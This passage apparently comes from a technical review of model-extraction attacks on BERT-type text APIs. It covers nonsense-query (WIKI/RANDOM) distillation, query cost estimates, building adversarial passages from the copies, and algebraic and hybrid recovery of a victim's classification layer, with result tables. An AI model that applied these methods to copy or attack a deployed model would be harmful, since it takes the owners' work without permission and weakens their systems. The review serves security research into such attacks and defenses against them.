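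A better encoder also improves the copy without more queries. When the attacker fine-tuned XLNet-large, a pretrained model that outperforms BERT-large on many tasks, the WIKI copy reached 89.2 F1 at 1x, about what BERT-large achieved with ten times as many queries. RANDOM gained less, rising from 79.1 to 80.9. An attacker using the smaller BERT-base against the same BERT-large victim got 81.2 from WIKI.

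Nizar and Kobren (2020), in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, repeated the SQuAD attack with BERT-base as both victim and copy. On 1,000 questions, the victim scored 89.9 F1, the WIKI copy 83.6 and the RANDOM copy 75.8. Krishna and colleagues had obtained 83.0 for WIKI with the same pairing of models, so the result is not specific to one team's setup. The attack does rely on the victim always returning a span. Against a SQuAD 2.0 model, which can decline to answer, Nizar and Kobren's WIKI copy scored only 57.9.

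The researchers wanted the copies to help them find the victim's weaknesses. Their method adds nonsense words to the end of a passage and keeps replacing them until the copy's best few answers are all wrong, then gives the altered passage to the victim. Passages prepared on the WIKI copy, the more accurate of the two, cut the victim's F1 from 89.9 to 42.4, while those prepared on the RANDOM copy cut it to 52.2.

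The $115 estimate for the SQuAD attack at 1x is based on Google's price per unit of up to 1,000 characters, so a longer passage counts as more than one unit. Krishna and colleagues' estimates for all the datasets fit a rate of $1 per 1,000 units after 5,000 free ones. At that rate, the SQuAD attack at 10x would cost about $1,200, so their statement that the most expensive attack cost around $500 must leave out the larger budgets on SQuAD and MNLI.

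These figures are rough for other reasons too. The team counted characters in the original datasets, not in the queries it generated, and WikiText-103 paragraphs may be longer or shorter. It extrapolated from other services on the grounds that a BERT-large model with one extra layer needs similar computation whatever the task, but a provider might charge quite differently. An attacker might also pay nothing, by automating requests to a public web page that uses the model.

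### Yes/no questions

BoolQ is the hard case. The victim answered 76.1% of the test questions correctly, while always answering "yes", the more common answer, would score 62.1%. The RANDOM copy failed to converge on a usable model, and Krishna and colleagues left it out of their results. The WIKI copy scored 66.8% at 1x, so its gain over always answering "yes" was about a third of the victim's. With 50 times the data, or 471,350 queries, it scored 72.7%, and its gain was about three quarters of the victim's.

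Even the copy's 66.8% may not mean it learned anything about how question and passage relate. Clark and colleagues trained BERT-large on BoolQ's passages and human answers without the questions, and it still reached 66.7%, perhaps because some kinds of passage go with "yes" more often. At 50x the copy scores six points higher, so by then it has probably learned something about that relationship.

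Krishna and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for RANDOM's failure, neither of which they tested: yes/no answers are a sparse signal for a fairly complex task, and the victim model's inaccuracy weakens that signal further.

A yes/no answer to a BoolQ question carries at most one bit of information. A 120-word passage contains 7,260 possible spans, so a SQuAD answer could carry up to 12.8 bits. The real figure is much lower because victim models usually return short, plausible spans, but a span still shows where in the passage the victim found its best match. Full probabilities add little to the BoolQ answers. In three of the four published examples, the victim assigned more than 99% probability to one answer, and a copy trained on hard labels reached 66.0% accuracy, nearly as high as one trained on the probabilities.

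Having only two possible outputs cannot fully explain the problem, however, because SST-2 also has two and RANDOM reached 90.1% there. The difficulty of the task must also matter. Single words can signal sentiment, and shared words can point to an answer span, but neither settles whether the answer to a BoolQ question is yes. Clark and colleagues found that classifiers using word overlap did no better than always answering "yes". In their analysis, the passage directly stated or denied what the question asked in only 38.7% of cases, and the rest required some further inference. A handful of words from the passage with "did" in front contains no claim to base such an inference on.

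The weak-victim explanation is less convincing on its own. A copy has to reproduce the victim's answers, including the mistakes, and an inaccurate model can still be consistent. The victim's weakness would matter if less accurate models answered nonsense more erratically, which is plausible but unmeasured. A good test would use a stronger victim, such as the BERT-large model that Clark and colleagues trained on MNLI before BoolQ. The MNLI training raised its accuracy on their development set from 78.1% to 82.2%. If copies of that model recovered a larger part of its margin, the victim's weakness would be a real cause.

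Label balance may also matter, as it seems to in NLI. The victim model answered "no" to both published WIKI examples for BoolQ, with probabilities of 99.48% and 99.76%. If it answers "no" to most nonsensical questions, each answer gives the attacker well under one bit of information. Krishna and colleagues do not report the proportions of "yes" and "no" answers.

The smaller query budget explains only some of the gap. A 1x budget on BoolQ is about a ninth of a 1x budget on SQuAD. But at 10x, the attacker sent more queries on BoolQ than it needed on SQuAD to produce a copy with 95% of the victim's F1, and the BoolQ copy still recovered under 60% of its victim's margin.

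An attacker could also try training the copy on MNLI first, as Clark and colleagues did with their models. This step improved BERT-large by nearly 10 points when they used only 1,000 BoolQ examples, and MNLI is free to download. Krishna and colleagues do not report trying it.

*MeaeQ* (2023), a later attack designed for small query budgets, covers only text classification and leaves more complex tasks to future work. Most of the attacks on large language models in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* take ready-made queries from a fixed pool, and others fill in prompt templates.

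## Why nonsensical pairs can train a working copy

WIKI pairs contain no sensible questions, and RANDOM pairs contain no sensible passages either. Copies trained on either set still answer most real SQuAD questions correctly. Researchers have offered three explanations. The first is distillation. If the victim applies the same rules to nonsense as to real text, its answers to nonsense reveal those rules. The second is that the encoder the attacker downloads already captures much about language, so it only has to learn the task. The third is that the pairs may resemble the victim's training data more than they appear to, because they share words and formatting with it. These explanations are compatible, and most of the experiments bear on more than one.

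### Where victims agree with each other

A model's answer to a nonsensical question depends partly on chance during training. In fine-tuning, the task layer starts from random values and the examples arrive in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their seed, and all five scored between 90 and 90.5 F1. The team then scored each model's answers against those of the others. The models agreed at 96.9 F1 on SQuAD's training questions and 90.4 on its development questions, but only at 53.0 on WIKI questions and 41.2 on RANDOM questions.

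If all five models return the same answer, it probably reflects what they share, namely the SQuAD data and the public encoder. An answer that only one model returns reflects that model's training run, and learning it should do little to help a copy with real questions. By this measure, much of an attacker's training data is noise.

Krishna and colleagues tested whether answers the five victim models agree on are more useful by ranking pools of RANDOM and WIKI pairs at the 10x budget by level of agreement. Copies trained on the highest-ranked pairs consistently beat copies trained on the same number of randomly chosen or low-ranked pairs, and the gap was widest for small training sets. A real attacker could not rank pairs this way because it requires several models trained on the victim's data. The researchers suggest measuring agreement among several copies instead, but left this to future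 work.

The copies seem to memorise much of the noise. On a small sample of WIKI questions from its own training set, a copy reproduced the victim's answers with 96.7 F1. On new WIKI questions, agreement fell to 59.2, not much above the 53.0 between two victims with different seeds. For RANDOM, the copy scored 50.5 on new questions, compared with 41.2 between victims. This rough comparison suggests that most of the agreement on new nonsense questions comes from behaviour that any BERT model trained on SQuAD would share, and that the copy learns only a little of what is specific to its own victim.

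### People given the same questions

The rules for building questions might have made some of the nonsense readable. To test this, Krishna and colleagues asked graduate students to answer sets of twenty questions, with three students per set. Two of the sets contained only nonsensical questions that all five victims had answered the same way, and a third contained real SQuAD questions as a control.

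| Question set | Exact match with the expected answer | F1 with the expected answer | F1 between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 77% | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| WIKI, victims unanimous | 23% | 32.8 | 45.3 |
| RANDOM, victims unanimous | 22% | 31.7 | 29.9 |

The expected answer is SQuAD's own for the real questions and the victims' shared answer for the nonsense.

Each set has only 60 answers, from three people answering twenty questions each, and WIKI and RANDOM differ by a single match, 14 against 13. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between these and the 46 matches on real questions. However, different people answered each set, and the nonsense questions came from those on which the victims were most consistent, so ordinary WIKI and RANDOM questions may be even harder to interpret.

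In interviews, the annotators described a common strategy of looking for words that the question shared with the passage and choosing a name or other entity as the answer. SQuAD models seem to rely on similar matching, yet this strategy produced the victim models' answer less than a quarter of the time. The victim models must therefore have relied on regularities that people did not spot, consistently enough for all five to agree.

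People and models found some of the same questions difficult. The study included two more sets of questions, on which the victim models' answers had no words in common. Annotators' agreement was only 25.5 F1 on the WIKI set and 11.7 on the RANDOM set.

### How trained models read scrambled text

Distillation from nonsense can work only if the victim applies the same rules to nonsense as to real text. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose two classes are separated by the line $y = \alpha x$. Suppose the attacker only cares about inputs with $x$ between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, two data points from anywhere are enough to recover $\alpha$. If the line bends at 20 and at 80, each outer segment has its own slope and intercept. The attacker then has five parameters to estimate, which takes at least six points, and a query outside the range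 reveals nothing about the part inside.

There is good evidence that language models apply their rules even to text that people find meaningless. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) alphabetically sorted the words of each hypothesis in real MNLI pairs. Crowdworkers judged 94% of a sample of the sorted texts to be meaningless, against 8% of the originals. A RoBERTa-base model trained on MNLI gave 79% of the sorted pairs the same label as before, with an average confidence of about 95%.

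The same team also used an alphabetically sorted copy of the premise as the hypothesis, which is close to the shuffled-premise condition in the NLI ablation. The model labeled 90.5% of these pairs as entailment.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, ran a similar test on six two-way classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language understanding benchmarks. They selected examples that the models classified correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five of the tasks, 75% to 90% of predictions stayed the same. The figure was 76% on RTE, an inference task, and 89% on QNLI, which is derived from SQuAD and asks whether a passage answers a question. On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to chance, so the models could detect scrambling when the task required it.

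A BERT-type model contains many attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. In models trained on sentence pairs, Pham and colleagues found heads that linked similar words in the two texts wherever those words appeared. Such a head would work on nonsense as well as on English, provided the two halves had words in common. This would help explain why the generators that reuse words from the first half in the second do much better than those that build the halves independently.

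However, shuffled text is an easier test than RANDOM or WIKI because it keeps all the original words, and they still fit together. Gupta and colleagues came closer to an attacker's pairs when they replaced the half of the tokens that mattered least to the prediction with random ones. The MNLI model then kept its label 63% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking labels at random. Evidently, some of the victim's rules still work after random replacement, but fewer than after shuffling.

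Conversely, Gupta and colleagues report that models trained only on sentences with scrambled word order do almost as well on normal sentences as models trained on normal ones. So a pretrained model can learn a task from meaningless text without a victim to imitate, as long as the words fit the labels. A RANDOM attacker has no such labels and has to get them from the victim.

### Distillation outside extraction attacks

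Two recent experiments show more directly that one model can learn from another's answers to unnatural inputs. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a GPT-2 model memorised 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. A second GPT-2 model, trained on the first one's outputs for 80% of the sequences, gave the right class for more than 60% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Since no rule connected the sequences to their classes, the first model's outputs must have leaked information about the sequences the second model hadn't seen.

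This leak depends on soft labels, which extraction does not seem to need. Krishna and colleagues' copies did almost as well with hard labels, and Keskar and colleagues used only hard labels. A hard label gives just the top answer, which can carry much less hidden information of this sort, so the leak is unlikely to be the main reason that nonsensical pairs work.

Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, studied a setting further from extraction but separated the teacher's contribution more cleanly. They trained small language models to match a larger model's next-word predictions, and distorted the input text early in training. The most effective distortion merged neighbouring tokens. For a model with 135 million parameters, it lowered the final loss by 0.025 nats compared with ordinary distillation, which had itself gained only 0.017 nats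 over training without a teacher. When they used the same merged inputs without a teacher, the loss was 0.03 nats higher than with plain training, so the benefit came from the teacher's predictions on the distorted text.

Distortion helped only up to a point. With mild noise, the teacher's predictions hardly differed from those on clean text. With heavy noise, they became uninformative, and the student did worse than under ordinary distillation. Cai and colleagues suggest that moderate noise helps the student learn patterns that stay stable in the teacher's predictions rather than details that change with each distortion. Krishna and colleagues' result for high-agreement pairs fits this idea, since the answers for those pairs stay the same when the seed changes.

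The parallel is limited because the students in this study finished their training on clean text, while an extraction attacker with no real data trains only on nonsense. When merged inputs took up 70% of the run, the students did worse than when trained without a teacher. Training only on nonsense is probably tolerable for the attacker because the encoder has already learned from real text before the attack begins.

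### What the attacker's encoder contributes

Krishna and colleagues tested all four combinations of BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and BERT-large, which has 24. They trained each copy on WIKI pairs.

| Victim | Copy | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

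The larger encoder makes a better copy of either victim. It adds about five points on both tasks when the victim is BERT-large, but only 0.6 on MNLI and 1.2 on SQuAD when the victim is BERT-base.

The last two rows show a more surprising result. A BERT-base copy did better with a BERT-base victim than with a BERT-large one, by 3.2 points on MNLI and 1.8 on SQuAD, although BERT-large is generally more accurate. One possible reason is that two models built on the same encoder respond to nonsense in similar ways, which makes the victim's answers easier to reproduce. Measuring agreement between BERT-base and BERT-large victims on WIKI pairs would test this, but the study measured agreement only among victims of one type.

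Using a strong encoder matters more than using the same encoder as the victim, which is why XLNet-large could beat BERT-large at copying a BERT-large victim. At the other extreme, the team tried QANet, a question answering network whose 1.3 million parameters all start from random values. They trained it with and without GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every context. The table gives F1 on real SQuAD questions.

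| Training questions | Source of the answers | XLNet-large | BERT-large | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | People | 92.8 | 90.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Real | Victim | – | – | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| WIKI | Victim | 89.2 | 86.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| RANDOM | Victim | 80.9 | 79.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

QANet learned as much from the victim's answers to real questions as from human answers. But replacing the real questions and their answers with nonsensical WIKI pairs lowered the score of QANet with GloVe by about 21 points, compared with 4.5 for BERT-large. A model that has not already learned how sentences work has to learn it from its training data, and WIKI's questions have no grammar to learn from.

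XLNet raised the copy's score mostly because it is better at SQuAD in general, and it made little or no better use of the nonsensical pairs than BERT-large did. XLNet fell 3.6 points short of its own score on real data with WIKI and 11.9 points short with RANDOM, while BERT-large fell 4.5 and 11.5 points short of its own.

BERT-large has over 200 times as many parameters as QANet and a different design, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Training BERT-large from random starting values would isolate it, though such a large model might not learn SQuAD well even from real questions. The two versions of QANet are easier to compare. Adding GloVe, which supplies rough word meanings, helped most where the training text was least like English, raising the score by 12.7 points with RANDOM, compared with 4.9 with WIKI and 9.2 with real questions and the victim's answers.

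Even without GloVe, QANet reached 54.0 F1 when trained on WIKI pairs and 43.2 when trained on RANDOM pairs, so a network can learn the beginnings of the task from the pairs alone. Keskar and colleagues overstate the result when they cite these experiments as evidence that extraction fails without pretraining. Pretraining makes the difference between a poor copy and one that is almost as good as the victim.

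### An English victim and a multilingual copy

Keskar's team made multilingual copies of an English NLI victim, which help to distinguish what a copy learns from the victim and what it learned in pretraining. They built the copies on XLM-R, an encoder similar in design to RoBERTa but pretrained on text in over 100 languages. The team sent the victim about as many random-word queries as there are pairs in MNLI.

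On MNLI's development set, where the victim scored 90.6%, the multilingual and English-only copies scored as follows:

| Copy's encoder | Base size | Large size |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, English only | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| XLM-R, multilingual | 69.0% | 78.6% |

Going from the base to the large size added more than nine points with either encoder. The multilingual encoder, XLM-R, scored almost six points lower at both sizes, although Keskar and colleagues write that it did not appreciably reduce performance. Some of the drop may reflect XLM-R's weaker English, and some may come from no longer matching the victim, which was a RoBERTa model.

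On XNLI, the large XLM-R copy averaged 68.0% over all 15 languages, compared with 77.0% in English. In every language but Greek, it beat an older type of neural network trained on all the real MNLI data.

The copy cannot have learned to handle Thai or Swahili from the queries or the victim, so that ability must come from XLM-R. But XLM-R cannot do the task on its own, because the layer that chooses among the three labels starts from random values. The copy's only information about the labels came from the victim's answers to nonsensical pairs. This is the clearest evidence that the copy needs both XLM-R's general knowledge and the victim's answers.

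The copy trained on nonsense also transferred to other languages about as well as a model trained on real pairs. Its average score over all the languages was 9.0 points below its English score, compared with a difference of 8.2 points for an XLM-R-Large model trained on all of MNLI. If the copy had only learned quirks of how the victim responds to strings of English words, it would probably have lost more in other languages.

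Adding a small sample of real MNLI pairs helped in English and in the other languages. The averages here are the means of the 15 published scores.

| Real MNLI pairs | When the copy saw them | English | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| 1% | Mixed with the nonsense | 82.1% | 72.1% |
| 1% | After extraction | 82.9% | 74.4% |
| 5% | Mixed with the nonsense | 84.9% | 75.3% |
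| 5% | After extraction | 86.2% | 76.9% |
| 10% | Mixed with the nonsense | 85.9% | 76.3% |
| 10% | After extraction | 87.4% | 77.8% |
| 100%, without extraction | – | 89.1% | 80.9% |

The first 1% of real data brought most of the improvement, and training on it after the extraction worked better every time than mixing it in. When 1% of MNLI is mixed in, nonsensical pairs outnumber the real ones a hundred to one, whereas in a separate round the real pairs determine the final updates to the copy's parameters. Cai and colleagues also trained their student models on distorted text first and clean text afterwards, but they did not compare the two orders.

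The experiment lacks an important control, a copy trained only on the small real sample. A large pretrained encoder can learn a lot from a few thousand labelled pairs, and BERT-large reached 81.9% on MNLI with a tenth of the real data and no extraction. The table therefore shows that real data improve a copy trained on nonsense, but not how much the nonsense still contributes once the attacker has real data. That contribution could be small when the attacker has 10% of the real data.

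### How close the pairs are to the victim's domain

Keskar and colleagues propose that nonsensical pairs work partly because pretrained models cannot easily distinguish them from real ones. They used a pretrained RoBERTa model to turn 1,000 nonsensical pairs and 1,000 real pairs from MNLI's development set into one vector each, then measured the distance from each vector to the nearest one among MNLI's training pairs. The distances for the two groups overlapped considerably, which the team took to mean that nonsensical pairs resemble the victim's normal input well enough for distillation to work.

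This evidence is weak. Two sets of vectors can lie at similar distances from the training data and still be easy to tell apart, for instance if they lie in different directions. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal vectors and output scores of a BERT-large victim, and it distinguished WIKI pairs from real MNLI pairs with 99.3% accuracy. The two studies used different models, but the vectors probably contain the information needed to recognise nonsense.

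An experiment on word choice provides stronger evidence. Keskar's team replaced the WikiText-103 vocabulary with words from scientific papers on COVID-19 and left the rest of the method unchanged. Frequent words in the new vocabulary included "influenza", "RNA" and "respiratory", whereas those in WikiText-103 include "television", "family" and "government". The XLM-R-Large copy's accuracy on MNLI dropped from 78.6% to about a third, which is chance level. The team concluded that extraction is unlikely to succeed when the queries and the victim come from different domains.

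The fall all the way to chance needs explaining, because the pairs still followed the three-word rule, and word overlap should have remained informative in any vocabulary. The victim may have returned the same label for almost every pair, which would have left the copy little to learn from. Training may also have failed, as it did for RANDOM on BoolQ. Keskar and colleagues report neither the distribution of labels nor a second attempt with another specialised vocabulary. The result shows that a bad vocabulary can ruin an attack, but it gives little indication of how quickly copies get worse as the vocabulary moves away from the victim's.

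Shafran and colleagues attacked an MNLI victim with Wikipedia sentences, strings of random real words, and strings assembled letter by letter. The letter strings were much less useful than the other two. Their explanation is that Wikipedia sentences, random words and MNLI share many common words, so the victim treats all three alike. By contrast, random images, which have little in common with photographs, made poor queries for an image classifier.

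Researchers also tried to break the link between the victim's answers to real and to unfamiliar inputs. They built a modified victim that answered normally when it was confident and otherwise gave wrong but consistent answers. With an image victim, the extra queries stopped being useful and sometimes did harm. With the MNLI victim, the effect was weaker for Wikipedia sentences and random words, because the victim was about as confident on many of these as on real pairs, so it still answered them normally. The experiment therefore never fully broke the link for nonsensical pairs.

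Shafran and colleagues treat confidence as a sign that a query lies within the victim's domain. This may overrate nonsensical queries, because a model can be highly confident in an answer that would have been different with another random seed. The disagreement among the five SQuAD victims suggests that this happens often, at least in question answering. None of these studies measured agreement among NLI victims, so it is unknown how many of their confident labels on nonsense would also change with the seed.

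*MeaeQ*, the text-classifier attack designed for small query budgets, provides more indirect support. It uses a ready-made inference model and what the provider reveals about its service to pick out relevant passages from a public corpus. It then clusters these passages and sends a representative selection to the victim. On four datasets, this produced copies closer to the victim than earlier methods did, with fewer queries. However, the method improves both relevance and variety, so the gains may not come from relevance alone.

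### Which explanations the experiments can separate

The results are consistent with a three-part explanation. The copy learns the task from the victim's answers, the encoder supplies the knowledge of language that the queries lack, and the closer the queries are to the victim's domain, the more informative each answer is. The multilingual copies support the first two parts well. Support for the third is more scattered and comes from the COVID-19 vocabulary, the letter strings and the advantage of WIKI over RANDOM.

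It is hard to tell whether pairs train better copies because they resemble SQuAD or because the victims agree on them. WIKI questions resemble SQuAD more than RANDOM ones do, the five victims agree on them more, and they train better copies. Within RANDOM, the pairs on which the victims agree may be those that look most like real questions. An experiment could match pairs for agreement while varying how closely they resemble SQuAD. If the copies were equally good, resemblance would matter only because it makes the victims agree.

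It is also unclear how much a copy depends on the victim's answers. If training mainly teaches the copy to match words, an attacker could answer the WIKI questions with a hand-written rule, such as returning the name nearest to the shared words, and train a usable model without sending any queries. The human study is evidence against this, because annotators who matched words seldom arrived at the victims' answers. It does not rule it out, though, since a copy might learn to answer real questions from answers that differ from the victim's. None of the studies trained the same encoder on the same nonsensical pairs with answers from another source.

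The COVID-19 result is similarly ambiguous. Scientific vocabulary is far from MNLI's, but it may also be harder for the copy's encoder, which has to represent the words before it can learn from the labels. Keskar and colleagues could have separated these effects by using the same word list to attack a victim trained on medical text. If that attack had succeeded, the distance from the victim's domain would have been the problem. If it had also failed, the cause would more likely be the copy's encoder or the word list itself.

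## Solving for the victim's classification layer

An attacker who already has the victim's encoder can calculate the last layer's weights instead of training them, by treating each of the victim's answers as a set of equations in those weights. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) developed this attack for BERT-type classifiers in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* and tested it on SST-2 and MNLI. They call the setting grey-box because the attacker can run the public encoder but cannot see the private layer or any changes the victim's owner made to the encoder.

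### Setting up the equations

The layer computes $f(y) = Ay + b$, where $y$ is the embedding, the single vector of $n$ numbers that the encoder passes to the layer. The weight matrix $A$ has one row per class, and $b$ adds a constant to each class's score. The resulting scores, before softmax, are called logits.

Earlier algebraic attacks found $A$ one column at a time, by raising a single entry of $y$ and observing how the logits changed. This doesn't work through a text API, because the attacker would have to find a text that the encoder turns into exactly the required vector. Zanella-Béguelin's team showed that the attacker only has to know the embeddings, not choose them. The attacker sends $N$ inputs to the victim, runs the same inputs through the public encoder and solves

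$$\begin{pmatrix} b & A \end{pmatrix} Y = Z$$

Each column of $Y$ is a 1 followed by one embedding, and the matching column of $Z$ holds the victim's logits for that input. In theory, $n+1$ inputs are enough if no column of $Y$ is a linear combination of the others. Vectors drawn uniformly at random from a cube meet this condition with probability 1. Real embeddings are not uniform, and if some columns are nearly linear combinations of others, small rounding errors can cause large errors in the weights. The attacker therefore collects more than $n+1$ inputs and takes the least-squares solution, which minimizes the total squared error.

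### Working from probabilities

APIs usually return probabilities, which contain slightly less information than logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 5, 4 and 3. If $a_i$ is row $i$ of $A$, the log probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = a_i \cdot y + b_i - \log \sum_k \exp(a_k \cdot y + b_k)$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts the log probability of class 1:

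$$p_i - p_1 = (a_i - a_1) \cdot y + (b_i - b_1)$$

These equations are linear again. The attacker sets the first row of weights and the first constant to zero and solves for the rest. Each recovered row is the victim's true row minus the same vector $a_1$, and each recovered constant is the true constant minus $b_1$. For any given input, this lowers all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. The attacker therefore cannot recover the original weights and constants, even from exact probabilities, but doesn't need them to reproduce the layer's outputs.

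*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) uses the same equations to recover a private layer on top of known image features. It also bounds the effect of imprecise answers. With $p$ inputs, a feature matrix $\Phi$ and typical errors of at most $\eta$ in the log-probability differences, the error in each recovered row is at most $\|\Phi^{-1}\|\sqrt{p}\,\eta$. The factor $\|\Phi^{-1}\|$ is large when the features are nearly linearly dependent. Extra queries are meant to reduce this instability.

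If the API returns only hard labels, there are no log probabilities to subtract. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), a paper on recovering deep networks' parameters, fits the output layer to hard labels with logistic regression. This approximates the layer but isn't guaranteed to find the true solution. The exact attack therefore needs an API that returns probabilities, but the learning-based attack does not.

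### The numbers for MNLI

BERT-base produces embeddings with 768 entries and MNLI has three classes, so $A$ has 3 × 768 entries and $b$ has three, for a total of 2,307. Setting one class's parameters to zero leaves 2 × 769, or 1,538, unknowns. Each pair the attacker sends yields two equations, one for each remaining class, so 769 suitable pairs would determine the layer. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used 1,536 pairs, twice the embedding size, which gives 3,072 equations. By comparison, the learning-based attack on MNLI uses 392,702 pairs at the 1x budget. At the rates behind Krishna and colleagues' cost estimates, 1,536 short queries would fit within the free allowance.

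The premise and hypothesis don't have to be related. An unrelated pair is as useful as a real one if its embedding is not a linear combination of those already collected. The victim can even answer "neutral" every time, because the small probabilities it gives the other two labels still supply the equations. This removes most of the difficulty of constructing informative pairs, but only if the attacker's encoder is the same as the victim's.

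### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

The attacker's encoder matches the victim's if the victim's owner froze the public encoder and trained only the last layer. More often the owner fine-tunes both, so the attacker's embeddings only approximate the victim's. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested both cases with BERT-base and BERT-small, which has four layers and 512-dimensional embeddings. They used the tasks' real test inputs as queries.

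| Task and encoder | Frozen: victim's accuracy | Frozen: agreement | Fine-tuned: victim's accuracy | Fine-tuned: agreement | Queries against fine-tuned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 75% | 100% | 91% | 83% | 1,821 |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 70% | 100% | 87% | 79% | 1,821 |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 43% | 100% | 83% | 44% | 3,456 |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 45% | 100% | 77% | 44% | 3,584 |

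Against frozen encoders, the attack needed 769 queries for BERT-base and 513 for BERT-small on SST-2. On MNLI, it needed twice as many queries as the embedding has dimensions, though the published table appears to swap the two counts, listing 1,024 for BERT-base and 1,536 for BERT-small. The copies were perfect, but copying the MNLI victims had little value because they were only 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than guessing.

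Fine-tuning improved the victims greatly but made the copies much worse. On SST-2, agreement was about ten points below that of the learning-based attack, which is a good result for 1,821 queries instead of 67,349. On MNLI, agreement was only about 11 points above the roughly one-third expected from guessing. The team also trained victims with intermediate learning rates for the encoder. As the rate rose, agreement fell from 100%. The copy's accuracy rose slightly at first, because the victim was improving, and then declined.

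Increasing the number of queries beyond twice the embedding size brought little improvement. On MNLI, agreement with the BERT-base victim was 41% after 1,536 real pairs and 44% after 3,456. For BERT-small, the published figures fall from 48% after 1,024 pairs to 44% after 3,584. This would be expected if the main problem is the wrong embeddings. More equations average out random errors, but they can't supply information about the pair that the public encoder leaves out of its embeddings.

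### Real and random pairs

The researchers also compared real queries with random ones, which were nonsense strings for SST-2 and pairs of such strings for MNLI. All the victims in this comparison had fine-tuned encoders, and the number of queries was twice the embedding size. The table gives agreement with the victim.

| Task and encoder | Real queries, real test inputs | Real queries, random test inputs | Random queries, real test inputs | Random queries, random test inputs |
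|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 81% | 89% | 63% | 90% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 74% | 76% | 67% | 86% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 41% | 21% | 36% | 74% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 48% | 39% | 33% | 88% |

The choice of queries matters again when the attacker's encoder differs from the victim's. A layer solved from random pairs agreed with the MNLI victims on 74% and 88% of other random pairs but was at or near chance on real ones. The least-squares solution corrects for the mismatch between the encoders only on the kind of input the attacker sent.

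High agreement on random pairs may also be weak evidence of a successful extraction. NLI victims rarely answer "entailment" when the two halves are unrelated, so a copy could score well on such pairs by repeating the most common label. Zanella-Béguelin's team doesn't report how often each label occurred.

They conclude that real queries are the better choice because they produce copies that do similarly well on real and random inputs. This is fairly accurate for SST-2, but the BERT-base copy on MNLI falls from 41% to 21%. Real queries also look like ordinary use, which makes the attack harder to detect.

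### Why inference may depend more on the encoder

The study doesn't explain why fine-tuning harms MNLI copies so much more. One plausible explanation is that the victim's encoder has to learn to compare the two texts during fine-tuning, and the attacker cannot see the fine-tuned encoder. The last layer of an NLI model only adds up weighted entries of a single vector, so the encoder must already have compared the premise with the hypothesis and put the result into that vector. BERT's pretraining taught it to tell whether one sentence followed another, which is a different relation from entailment. Sentiment classification may require less change to the encoder, because the public encoder already represents whether a word is positive or negative.

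The accuracy of the frozen victims is consistent with this explanation. Training only the last layer of BERT-base gave about three fifths of the fine-tuned model's improvement in accuracy over guessing on SST-2, but only about a fifth on MNLI.

MNLI's third label is unlikely to be the main reason. The study's later experiments include AG News, a task of sorting news articles into four topics. With only twice as many queries as embedding dimensions, learning-based copies reached 85% to 90% accuracy on AG News, compared with 32% to 38% on MNLI. The difficulty of MNLI, rather than its paired inputs, is harder to rule out as the reason. Measuring how far fine-tuning moves the embeddings for a difficult single-text task and an easy paired one would help to separate these two explanations.

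### Learning the encoder, then solving the layer

The hybrid attack first uses the learning-based attack to approximate the victim's encoder more closely. The attacker fine-tunes a copy on the victim's probabilities for WIKI queries, discards the copy's last layer and runs the same queries through the remaining encoder to get new embeddings. Solving the equations with these embeddings gives a replacement layer. This step takes little computation, and it needs no new queries because it reuses the victim's probabilities.

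It can help because the two layers come from different optimisation problems. Training minimises cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, while the algebraic step solves for the weights that best fit the differences in log probability, with no such penalty.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the hybrid on SST-2, MNLI and AG News with six architectures, using the same architecture for the victim and the copy in each test. These are the MNLI results with 39,270 WIKI pairs, a tenth the size of the training set.

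| Architecture | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy, learning only | Accuracy, hybrid | Agreement, learning only | Agreement, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 77.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| DistilBERT | 81.2% | 61.3% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 69.4% |
| BERT-base | 84.6% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 75.2% | 74.7% |
| ALBERT-base | 84.9% | 40.6% | 40.7% | 41.2% | 41.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.1% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 72.4% | 73.7% |
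| XLNet-base | 87.1% | 70.9% | 72.9% | 74.3% | 76.1% |

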